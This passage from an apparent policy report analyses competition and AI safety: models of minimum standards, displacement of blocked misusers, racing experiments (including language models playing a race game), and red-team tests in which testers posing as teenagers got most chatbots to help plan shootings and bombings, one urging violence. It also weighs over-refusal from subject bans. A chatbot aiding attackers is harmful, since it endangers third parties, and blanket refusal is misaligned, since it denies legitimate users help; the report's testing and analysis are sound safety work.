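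Reputation also gives large firms more reason to respond. A scandal over one product can drive customers away from everything else a famous company sells, while the owner of an obscure app can reopen it under another name. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) adds that new companies may face less public scrutiny because they have fewer users, and less regulatory scrutiny because rules often focus on the models that took the most resources to train. Its model assumes these differences, so its results are not evidence that small firms escape criticism.

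Small firms also have some advantages. Their products are often narrower, which makes them easier to protect from misuse. An app that places furniture in photographs of empty rooms can refuse every picture containing a person. A general image generator would disappoint most of its customers if it did the same. At a five-person company, the person who reads a complaint may also be able to fix the filter the same day.

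A small firm may also depend on a few partners. If one app store brings in nearly all its customers, removal from that store would end the business, so the threat of removal can matter more to the firm than any lawsuit. A large company with its own website and several other products has less to fear from removal. The partner's influence over the small firm disappears if the partner never checks what the firm is doing.

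A small deployer can buy safeguards that it could not build. In Tsoy's model of a developer and competing deployers, each deployer aims for a certain level of safety and pays only for what the developer has not already provided, so it spends nothing if the developer has already reached that level. Tsoy finds that safety is generally lower when deployers use an open-weight model, because they no longer benefit from a provider's continuing safety work. A deployer's choice of supplier may therefore affect safety more than its size does.

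### Where blocked users go

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to misuse an image generator, 600 use a firm that starts blocking them. If 30% of those 600 move to another provider, these 180 people and the 400 who were never blocked make 580 people still misusing a generator, a fall of 42%. If 90% of the 600 move, the total is 940, a fall of only 6%.

In general, misuse falls by s(1 − d), where s is the share of all misusers who use the firm that blocks them and d is the fraction of those blocked who move to another provider. This assumes that those who move cause as much harm as before. They may cause more if the new provider has no limits. If each of them makes m times as many images, the reduction becomes s(1 − dm). With 90% moving and each making 20% more images, total misuse would rise by about 5%. With 30% moving, each would have to make more than three times as many images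 for total misuse to rise.

The fraction of misusers who move also affects how much is gained by including every firm. The table shows how far misuse falls as more firms block it, assuming that each of ten firms starts with 100 of the 1,000 misusers and that those who move always find a firm still open to them, if there is one.

| Share of blocked users who move | One firm blocks | Nine firms block | All ten block |
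| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7% | 63% | 100% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 100% |

If nine out of ten firms are careful, they can prevent most misuse when few of the users they block move to the tenth, but very little when most do. The second case is the best argument for a minimum standard that covers every firm. In that case, a careful firm's efforts may also look useless when measured alone, even though the standard could not work without them.

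The last column overstates the reduction in misuse, because blocked users can also turn to open-weight models. If half of them did so, the ten firms acting together would cut misuse by 50% instead of ending it. Open-weight models raise the share of blocked users who can move elsewhere and limit what any standard for companies can achieve.

People who can move may not bother. Downloading a model, finding a variant that makes sexual images and getting it to run all take time and some skill. Suppose the most time each of the 600 blocked users would spend on this is spread evenly between zero and ten hours. If an alternative takes one hour to find and set up, 90% of them will move, but if it takes seven hours, only 30% will. In the opening example, the extra six hours would increase the reduction in misuse from 6% to 42%.

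Nudifiers save users the hours of work needed to use the underlying model directly. Closing a nudifier leaves that model in circulation, but anyone who wants to use it must then do the work themselves. Gatekeepers can therefore reduce misuse even of open-weight models.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

A minimum standard has to apply to someone, and AI products usually have at least two makers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify as precisely as they can the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. That actor would often be the deployer, which knows its customers and how they use the product.

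Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this advice can go wrong. In their model, a developer first chooses how much to invest in an AI system's performance and safety. A deployer then improves both further and sells the product. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

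The table gives results for their simplest case, in which the firms split revenue equally and safety is as valuable as performance. The figures follow from their equations, and the safety scale is arbitrary.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by deployer | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
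| Floor of 0.4 for deployer only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Floor of 0.6 for deployer only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Floor of 0.4 for developer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Floor of 0.5 for developer and 1.0 for finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Without a rule, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Requiring the deployer to meet a floor of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though it already exceeds that floor. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 regardless, so it stops investing in safety and still collects half the revenue. The deployer then does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum. In this case, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. Below 0.375 the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and above 0.5 the floor makes the product safer.

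In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. Suppliers may then check less because they expect restaurants to catch any problems. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the single actor best placed to prevent harm, because a rule for one firm changes what the others do.

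A minimum standard for the developer alone never backfires in the model. Suitable standards for both firms can raise each firm's profit. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm earns 17% more. Without the rule, both would have liked to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard below what deployers already do changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces investment by either the developer or the deployers. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model, which simplifies costs and does not directly represent competition between deployers or bargaining over fees.

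The equations suggest a more specific explanation. In the Laufer model's simplest case, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A floor forces the deployer to fill the gap, which protects the developer from this loss. In Tsoy's model, deployers fill the gap anyway because accidents cost them money, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. The firms in Tsoy's model also agree on fees after the developer has invested, so a developer with a less safe model has less to sell. In the Laufer model, the firms agree on how to share the revenue before the developer invests.

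Misuse fits neither model perfectly. Deployers lose little when strangers are harmed, so they may not make up for a developer's neglect as they do in Tsoy's model. Laufer and colleagues point out that a weak rule cannot backfire if firms would otherwise invest nothing in safety, so such a rule is unlikely to make a nudifier worse. The danger is greater with a careful developer that now trains its model to refuse harmful requests, because it might leave that work to its deployers once the law made them responsible.

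Both models also have relevant limitations. Laufer and colleagues' main analysis includes only one deployer, so nobody can move to a less careful rival. Tsoy includes several but assumes they are alike and that the regulator catches every violation. If enforcement reached only well-known firms, a strict rule could drive misusers to lesser-known ones.

### Whether standards protect large firms

A common objection to minimum standards is that only large companies can afford them, so the standards protect the companies already at the top. Jagadeesan and colleagues formalize part of this argument. In their model, an established company and a newcomer each divide their training data between examples that make their AI model more useful and examples that make it safer. Each wants to build the most useful AI model it can without causing a scandal, but the newcomer can get away with more safety violations.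 The researchers then calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance.

Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the newcomer can catch up with a limited amount of data even if its rival has an infinite amount, because the rival must give up some performance for safety. The newcomer needs much more data as the two companies' safety limits get closer. With settings based on real language models, halving the gap multiplies that amount by about eight, and by fifteen or more once the gap is small. A common standard that closed the gap would therefore make entry harder.

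However, the newcomer in this model gets its advantage by being less safe. Its customers get a more useful product, but other people may be harmed. The advantage also depends on how much safety reduces performance. Closing the accounts of people who make nude pictures of their colleagues hardly affects anyone else's use of an image generator, so a rule requiring it would do little harm to an honest newcomer.

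Whether a newcomer can afford to comply depends on whether it trains large models or only deploys them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that safety testing is too cheap to cause concentration in an industry where training one model may cost $1 billion by 2027. If testing cost $1 million, it would add 0.1% to that. This argument works for the largest developers, but not for a deployer with yearly revenue of $2 million, which would spend half its revenue on the same test.

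A standard for how firms respond to misuse can be easier for small firms to meet than a standard for paperwork. An annual audit costs a firm money even if nobody misuses its product, but a duty to act on reports within two days costs little when there are few reports. The small firm still needs someone to receive them, and a sudden wave of misuse could overwhelm it. It could then switch off the misused feature until it caught up, so that the firm would bear the burden instead of the victims of the misuse.

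Open-weight developers have a separate complaint, because they cannot comply with a duty to fix copies that other people have downloaded. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. For misuse, cleaner training data and takedowns by hosting sites are less burdensome, and neither requires the developer to control downloaded copies.

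Lawmakers often try to meet the objection by exempting small firms, but displacement makes this risky. If nine of the ten firms in the earlier table had to block misuse and the tenth was exempt, misuse would fall by 63% with 30% of blocked users moving to the exempt firm, but by only 9% with 90% moving. At 90%, the exempt firm would have 910 misusers instead of 100, so an exemption based on size would have to end as soon as the firm began to attract displaced misusers.

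## Laboratory experiments on racing

Economic models assume that competitors work out and make their best choice. Real people often don't, so experimenters pay volunteers to play similar games and watch what they do. An experimenter can change one feature of a game and keep the rest the same, which nobody can do with real AI companies. The drawback is that the players are strangers competing for a few pounds.

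### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

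The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% group had a 30% chance of a setback. A loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

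The table shows the average points a player would earn in a nine-round race under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
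| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a Safe rival, always choosing Unsafe is a bad plan when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, but choosing it once is a very good plan even at 90%, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize and the chance of a setback is only 10%. If the rival responds by choosing Unsafe too, the lead disappears and both players have taken on risk only for the extra round pay.

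### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help explain their behavior in the race.

Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race. The study could have missed a small effect, but the higher risk clearly did not make people much more careful. They may still have considered the risk, since taking a small lead was worth almost as much at 90% as at 60%.

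After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers ran the groups on different dates, and 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk and accounted for the pairing of players.

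### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. To look for other patterns in the choices, they ran regressions, the main ones covering 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on.

People chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. The coefficient was 0.607 in a logistic regression, a method for estimating how different factors change the odds of a choice. This means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If someone would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance would rise to 65%, though given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 73%. These numbers apply to players who were roughly level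 and had just chosen Safe themselves. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was larger, with odds about 2.7 times as high.

People also chose Unsafe less when they were ahead, but this finding is much weaker. Each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe, but the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction if the player had just chosen Unsafe. The result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the regression. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

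If people choose Unsafe more when they are behind, they may be trying to earn more points rather than acting from fear of losing. A player who is too far behind to win earns 1.4 points more per round by choosing Unsafe and faces no setback.

Exploratory findings like these deserve less trust than successful predictions, because researchers who look at many combinations of factors will find some patterns by chance. The copying pattern is fairly robust, because it appeared in every version of the main regression that included the opponent's last choice. But in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the increase narrowly missed significance. That regression allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, which may hide some of the partners' influence on each other.

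Neither regression proves that one player's choice caused the other's. An opponent who chose Unsafe may have been responding to something the player did two rounds earlier. Experimenters could test for causation by pairing people with a computer that chooses at random and telling them so.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main regression on the same 338 people and got almost exactly the same coefficients. This confirms the arithmetic, but Han worked on both papers, and the finding still needs a test on new volunteers.

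Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pham and colleagues report that, with standard settings, it predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players were much less sensitive to risk. The model came closer to their behaviour only when the researchers made its players much less responsive to earnings and more likely to switch strategies at random.

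### Does having a rival matter at all?

Everyone in the AI race experiment had a rival, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful without one. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, made that comparison on a large scale. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then assigned 18,123 people at random to the experiments and to a competing or non-competing group within each. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie to win a bonus. In another, they competed at a tedious task for £10, then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

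Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations, so a random person from the competing group would behave worse than a random person from the other group roughly 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Results varied widely between designs. By the study's strict standard, four designs gave clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse and one that it made behaviour better. Huber and colleagues estimate that a design picked at random could plausibly give anything from a moderate harmful effect to a smaller beneficial one. The AI race is also a single design, so a different game might have produced different behaviour.

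### Patent races and tournaments

Older experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and compete to finish first, found different behavior among people who fall behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 volunteers ran 470 races. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 units of effort, with the second unit costing three times as much as the first. Tied players invested about 1.7 units on average, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

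The different rules probably explain much of the contrast between the patent races and the AI race. A follower in a patent race had to pay for effort that would probably be wasted, while a follower in the AI race was paid more for choosing Unsafe. Real AI firms face both situations, because training a better model to catch up is expensive but skipping a safety test saves money. A firm that falls behind might therefore give up or cut corners on safety, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

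Other patent-race results are mixed. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers fairly close behind. Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made level players invest more and those behind invest less. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who did not, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If firms behave similarly, an agreement to hold back will be hardest to keep when the prize seems close.

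According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people in tournaments, where pay depends on rank, often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the money. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) provides some independent evidence that people copy their competitors. When players spent money on a contest at the same time, they spent about 50% more than theory predicts for people trying to maximise their earnings. When they took turns, later players tended to match what earlier players had spent.

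### AI models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the two-player AI race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of the choices by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% by Claude Opus 5. Three Google Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54% compared with their 56%, but people differed from one another far more than most of the models differed from race to race. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a much stronger response to risk than people had shown.

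GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time across the same races. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players increased, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the effect of adding rivals alone is unknown.

These results are a poor guide to how companies behave. A model's choices depended heavily on its instructions. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22% of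 the time. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play developers, regulators and users, also found that the models did not always behave as game theory predicts.

### From volunteers to companies

The biggest difference between the experimental AI race and misuse is that players who chose Unsafe risked their own winnings, whereas misuse mostly harms outsiders. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time despite that risk. They might choose it even more often if a stranger bore the loss, though some might refuse to harm someone else for £2. An experimenter could test this by taking the cost of a setback from a third person's pay.

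Companies also decide differently from the volunteers, who each had two minutes to choose, alone and anonymously. In a company, engineers, lawyers and managers discuss a decision, which may prevent a reckless choice or encourage one. A company also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and the press, which the game left out. These pressures could make it more careful than the volunteers were, especially if its misuse problem is likely to become public.

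Players' tendency to copy their opponents is the finding most likely to apply to companies, because firms watch their rivals closely. But players in the AI race experiment saw every choice their opponent made. A firm can see that a rival has started to allow edits to photographs of real people, but it usually can't see how long the rival takes to answer a victim's complaint. Copying should therefore affect launches and content rules more than response times. It could also help a careful firm, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so.

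The experiments provide little evidence on whether smaller firms are less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han gave both players the same resources, while Kassab and Xie gave some players a head start but no extra money. A player who is behind differs from a small company, which may lead a niche market, and from a large company that entered late and can afford to catch up.

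## Side-by-side tests of how products handle harmful requests

Side-by-side tests examine products that real companies sell, whereas the racing experiments used volunteers who pretended to run AI companies. Testers send the same harmful requests to several products, sort the answers into help and refusals, and compare the totals. Because the requests are the same, a gap too large to be chance must come from the products, and so from their makers' decisions about training, filters and rules.

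These tests show whether a product helps a dangerous user, but not what the company does after learning of such a case. To measure the company's response, testers would have to report the failures, wait, and send the same requests again.

### Ten chatbots and a pretend 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots popular with teenagers in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys. Hart (2026) reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that they acted out 18 scenarios, including school attacks, assassinations and bombings. Nine were set in the United States and nine in Ireland.

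Each scenario had four prompts. The first two hinted at violent intentions, for example by asking how to make bullies sorry and then about famous school shooters. The last two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the testers tried every combination twice and collected 720 answers. That is 72 per chatbot, which matches 18 scenarios with two requests for help, each sent twice.

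On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of answers and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The table combines Engadget's figures for the two worst products with ChatGPT's rate from the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* and the refusal rates for Claude and My AI from Euronews (2026). The figures for Claude and My AI are upper limits because they count every non-refusal as help.

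| Product | Company | Answers that helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Perplexity, a start-up known for AI search | 100% |
| Meta AI | Meta, one of the world's largest companies | 97% |
| Gemini | Google, one of the world's largest companies | Over 50% |
| Copilot | Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies | Over 50% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models | Over 50% |
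| Character.AI | Character.AI, a start-up offering role-play characters | Over 50% |
| Replika | Luka, a small maker of companion apps | Over 50% |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, a leading developer | 61% |
| My AI | Snap, the owner of Snapchat | At most 46% |
| Claude | Anthropic, a leading developer | At most 32% |

The five products marked "over 50%" must have averaged about 83% or slightly more for all ten to average 75%. ChatGPT's rate was therefore closer to My AI's than to the average of those five, although the study's headline counted ChatGPT but not My AI among the eight chatbots that typically helped.

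Claude's lead was larger on discouragement. It tried to dissuade the user in 76% of its answers, which made up nearly two thirds of all the discouraging answers in the study. The other nine chatbots did so about 5% of the time. Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused to help, so at least a few of its answers discouraged violence without refusing. A warning is a poor safeguard if the chatbot helps anyway. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles.

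Character.AI was the only product that urged users to commit violence, which it did in seven answers. In six of those cases, it also helped with planning. After one such suggestion, the product displayed a notice that its content filter had been triggered, so it had a second layer of protection, but that layer acted too late. The testers used a character from a Japanese comic, and other characters on the product might have answered differently.

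American accounts received help 76% of the time, which implies about 74% for the Irish ones. The scenarios in the two countries were not identical, but these results don't suggest that the companies protected European teenagers much better.

### How far to trust the ranking

Seventy-two answers per product are enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but too few to rank products with similar scores. The usual formula for sampling error gives a plausible range of 57% to 79% for Claude's refusal rate of 68%, and 43% to 66% for My AI's 54%. A second set of similar questions might have put My AI below 50%. The gap between My AI and ChatGPT could also be due to chance. If asking the same question twice usually produced the same answer, the second run added little information and the true ranges are wider.

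The scoring also involved judgement. A list of nearby gun shops is clearly useful to an attacker, but a general answer on the history of school shootings that mentions a weapon is harder to classify. Another team might have scored such answers differently. That could change a score of 61% substantially, but it would be unlikely to help a product that never refused.

### What the companies said

OpenAI called the research methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to detect and refuse more requests about violence. Google said the testers had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem and was working on recognising bad intentions when prompts "appear benign". The Irish Examiner reported all three replies. Hart adds that Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers, while Character.AI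 pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters were fictional.

The study has weaknesses that could support OpenAI's charge, mainly the small number of answers and a headline that lumps 61% together with 100%. But the companies knew what their own products had to handle, and the prompts did not rely on tricks. When asked where to buy knives in Dublin, Claude listed the user's earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school, and refused because of the pattern. Those earlier questions were available to any chatbot that keeps track of a conversation.

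Google's point about versions is fair. Developers replace their models every few months, so a score may describe a product that is no longer available when the score is published. But a newer model isn't always safer. Kaun (2026), in a presentation of the Center's work, describes an earlier comparison using prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4 model, even though OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 with a new method for answering risky questions safely. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for the older model.

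The companies' announcements therefore do not show how quickly they responded. Meta's fix might have worked the same day or not at all, and Google might have improved Gemini because a new model was due, not because of the study. Finding out would require sending the original prompts to the new versions. The closest thing to a check on OpenAI's reply is an informal test by a Mother Jones reporter (2026), who in April still got ChatGPT to help with a simulated attack after some initial resistance. One conversation shows that the safeguards could still fail, but not whether they failed less often than in December.

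The Center doubted that Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic had rolled back a longstanding safety pledge after the test. The rollback is a reason to repeat the test, but it doesn't mean Claude would do worse, since a company can weaken a policy about future models without changing how its current chatbot handles a violent teenager.

### Scores and company size

None of the products from Google, Microsoft and Meta, by far the largest companies in the table, refused most of the time. Neither did those from the much smaller Perplexity, Character.AI and Replika's maker. A start-up made one of the two least safe chatbots, and a very large company made the other.

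Ten companies are too few to show much about the effect of size. If size made no difference, there would still be a 47% chance that the two products that mostly refused both came from outside the three giants, so the giants' poor showing is weak evidence that size matters. A rank correlation, a common measure of such relationships, is 0 when the order by size is unrelated to the order by score and 1 when the two orders match. With ten companies, it has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate tendency for smaller firms to do worse would probably go unnoticed.

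Meta has ample money and staff, but its chatbot helped in 70 of 72 answers. By this test's measure, Meta was one of the less careful firms despite its size, which shows that resources do not guarantee a working safeguard.

The test did not include very small firms. The testers picked products that many teenagers use, which excluded one-person apps and nudifiers, and even Replika is well known in its niche. The test therefore cannot show whether obscure firms do worse. It also left out Grok, whose sexualised images caused a scandal soon afterwards.

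Gizmodo describes Snap's My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, making Snap a deployer of OpenAI's technology, yet My AI helped with harmful requests less often than ChatGPT did. If the difference is real, Snap may have added its own instructions or filters, or used a different version of the model. Perplexity, which has relied heavily on other developers' models, finished last. A deployer's choice of supplier may in theory matter more to safety than the deployer's size, but these two scores suggest that what it does with the supplier's model matters too.

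DeepSeek's and Meta's chatbots both did badly. Both companies have released open-weight models, and downloaded copies of these are difficult to control. But the testers used the companies' own hosted chatbots, so that difficulty does not excuse the results.

Competition evidently did not force every company down to the level of the least careful. All ten products were competing for users in the same months, yet the share of helpful answers ranged from at most 32% to 100%. Competition may still have made all ten products less safe, including Claude. A comparison made at a single moment cannot rule that out, because every chatbot in it had rivals.

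Claude scored well, but few teenagers use it. In a Pew Research Center survey summarised in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot, 9% Character.AI and 3% Claude. The order was similar among adults in February 2026, with 44% using ChatGPT and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

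The teenagers' figures add up to 128%, and 64% of teenagers had used any chatbot, so those who had used one had tried, on average, two of these six. That makes displacement easy, because someone refused by Claude needs no technical skill to ask another chatbot and may already have its app on their phone. Someone who turns to a downloadable image model, by contrast, has to install it and get it to run.

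### Tests by governments and rivals

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, reached a bleaker result in November 2026. Posing as ordinary users, they got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all to help plan attacks, according to Meyer (2026), *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* adds that the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee was preparing hearings.

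This is consistent with Claude's better score in the CCDH test, since a product can fail less often than its rivals and still fail. Suppose a user makes five attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. A chatbot that refuses 68% of the time has an 85% chance of helping at least once, and one that refuses only 39% of the time has a 99% chance. The gap between them shrinks from 29 percentage points after one attempt to 14 after five. A high refusal rate therefore does much less to stop people who keep trying than people who ask once and give up, unless the company also notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

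Safeguards differ even among the best-funded developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports a large gap in how well the safeguards of four leading developers held up.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models by trying to get them to help with dangerous tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with several, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests*. Such results do not directly show how a finished product will behave, because a chatbot may have filters that testers with direct access to the model don't encounter, or a deployer may have removed some of the model's protections.

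Meta tested its rivals less openly. Its contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Tests like these show a company how strict its rivals' chatbots are, so it could copy their refusals, much as players in the laboratory copied their opponents' choices.

All of these testers have an interest in the outcome. A developer would like its rivals to look bad, or at least no better than itself. The CCDH campaigns for regulation, and Kaun's presentation follows the results with a request that the European Union apply its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to all chatbots. Alarming findings help an advocacy group win attention and support for its proposals.

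That is a good reason to examine the Center's choices, such as its scenarios and its 50% line, but a poor reason to dismiss the answers it collected, which anyone with an account could try to reproduce. Its interpretation deserves more suspicion. Kaun writes that Claude proves guardrails are possible and that most companies "just choose not to use them". Claude's results do show that a chatbot can refuse far more often than most did. But Claude still failed to refuse in 23 of 72 answers, and the Center's chief executive thought such requests called for "an immediate and total refusal". No company had shown how to reach that standard. The chatbots' answers are not evidence of whether the other companies chose their lower scores, failed to notice them, or tried to do better and fell short.

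### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly in the CCDH test, because every scenario involved a would-be attacker, but it would be useless. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, also harms people, though much less severely. They include the novelist researching a crime, the teacher preparing a lesson on extremism, and the frightened pupil who wants to know what to do if a shooting happens.

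The final questions in the scenarios are hard to judge because most would be innocent if asked alone, which is presumably what Meta meant by prompts that appear benign. New parents look for maps of schools, and cooks and anglers buy knives. The testers put warning signs in the two earlier prompts so that a chatbot could tell the difference. Refusals quoted in press reports suggest that the two best products used those signs differently. Claude's answer about knives referred to the whole conversation, while My AI's answer, as reported in the Irish Examiner, was that it could not provide information about buying guns. That sounds like a ban on the subject, which would treat a hunter and a school shooter alike. Two answers are not enough to establish how either product usually works, but a refusal would score the same whether it was based on the conversation or the subject.

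An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot where to buy a gun nearby, and ten of them are planning an attack. A ban on the subject turns away all ten, along with 999,990 other people. Also suppose that eight of the ten attackers, but only one in a thousand of the other users, have said something earlier that suggests violence. A chatbot that refuses only when it sees such a sign turns away eight attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. More than 99% of its refusals are still mistakes, but it refuses one harmless user in a thousand instead of all of them. The people it wrongly refuses have been talking about violence, and some of them may be glad of the crisis line that Claude offered.

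Testers could measure both how often a product answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones by pairing each dangerous conversation with a harmless one that ends in the same request. For example, one tester might ask about revenge and then for a school map, while another asks about moving house and then for the same map. The best product would refuse the first request for the map and answer the second. Without the harmless conversations, a ranking by refusals would give the same score to a product that refuses only dangerous requests and one that also refuses harmless ones.

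This objection weakens the case for the ranking less than it might seem to. Perplexity's 100% and Meta AI's 97% rates cannot be explained by an effort to avoid refusing innocent anglers, because the testers had said they were angry before making their requests. The objection would have more force if a regulator or an app store required a minimum refusal score. The easiest way to pass would be to ban whole subjects, and a small firm without the staff to build anything more precise would be most likely to do that.

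### From a bad answer to an injury

The testers were only posing as attackers, so it is hard to tell how many people the same answers would hurt in real life. A bad answer leads to an injury only if it reaches someone who means harm and helps them do something they would otherwise have failed at or never tried. Much of what the chatbots supplied was also available elsewhere. For example, an attacker can find a school's address or a gun shop with an ordinary search engine.

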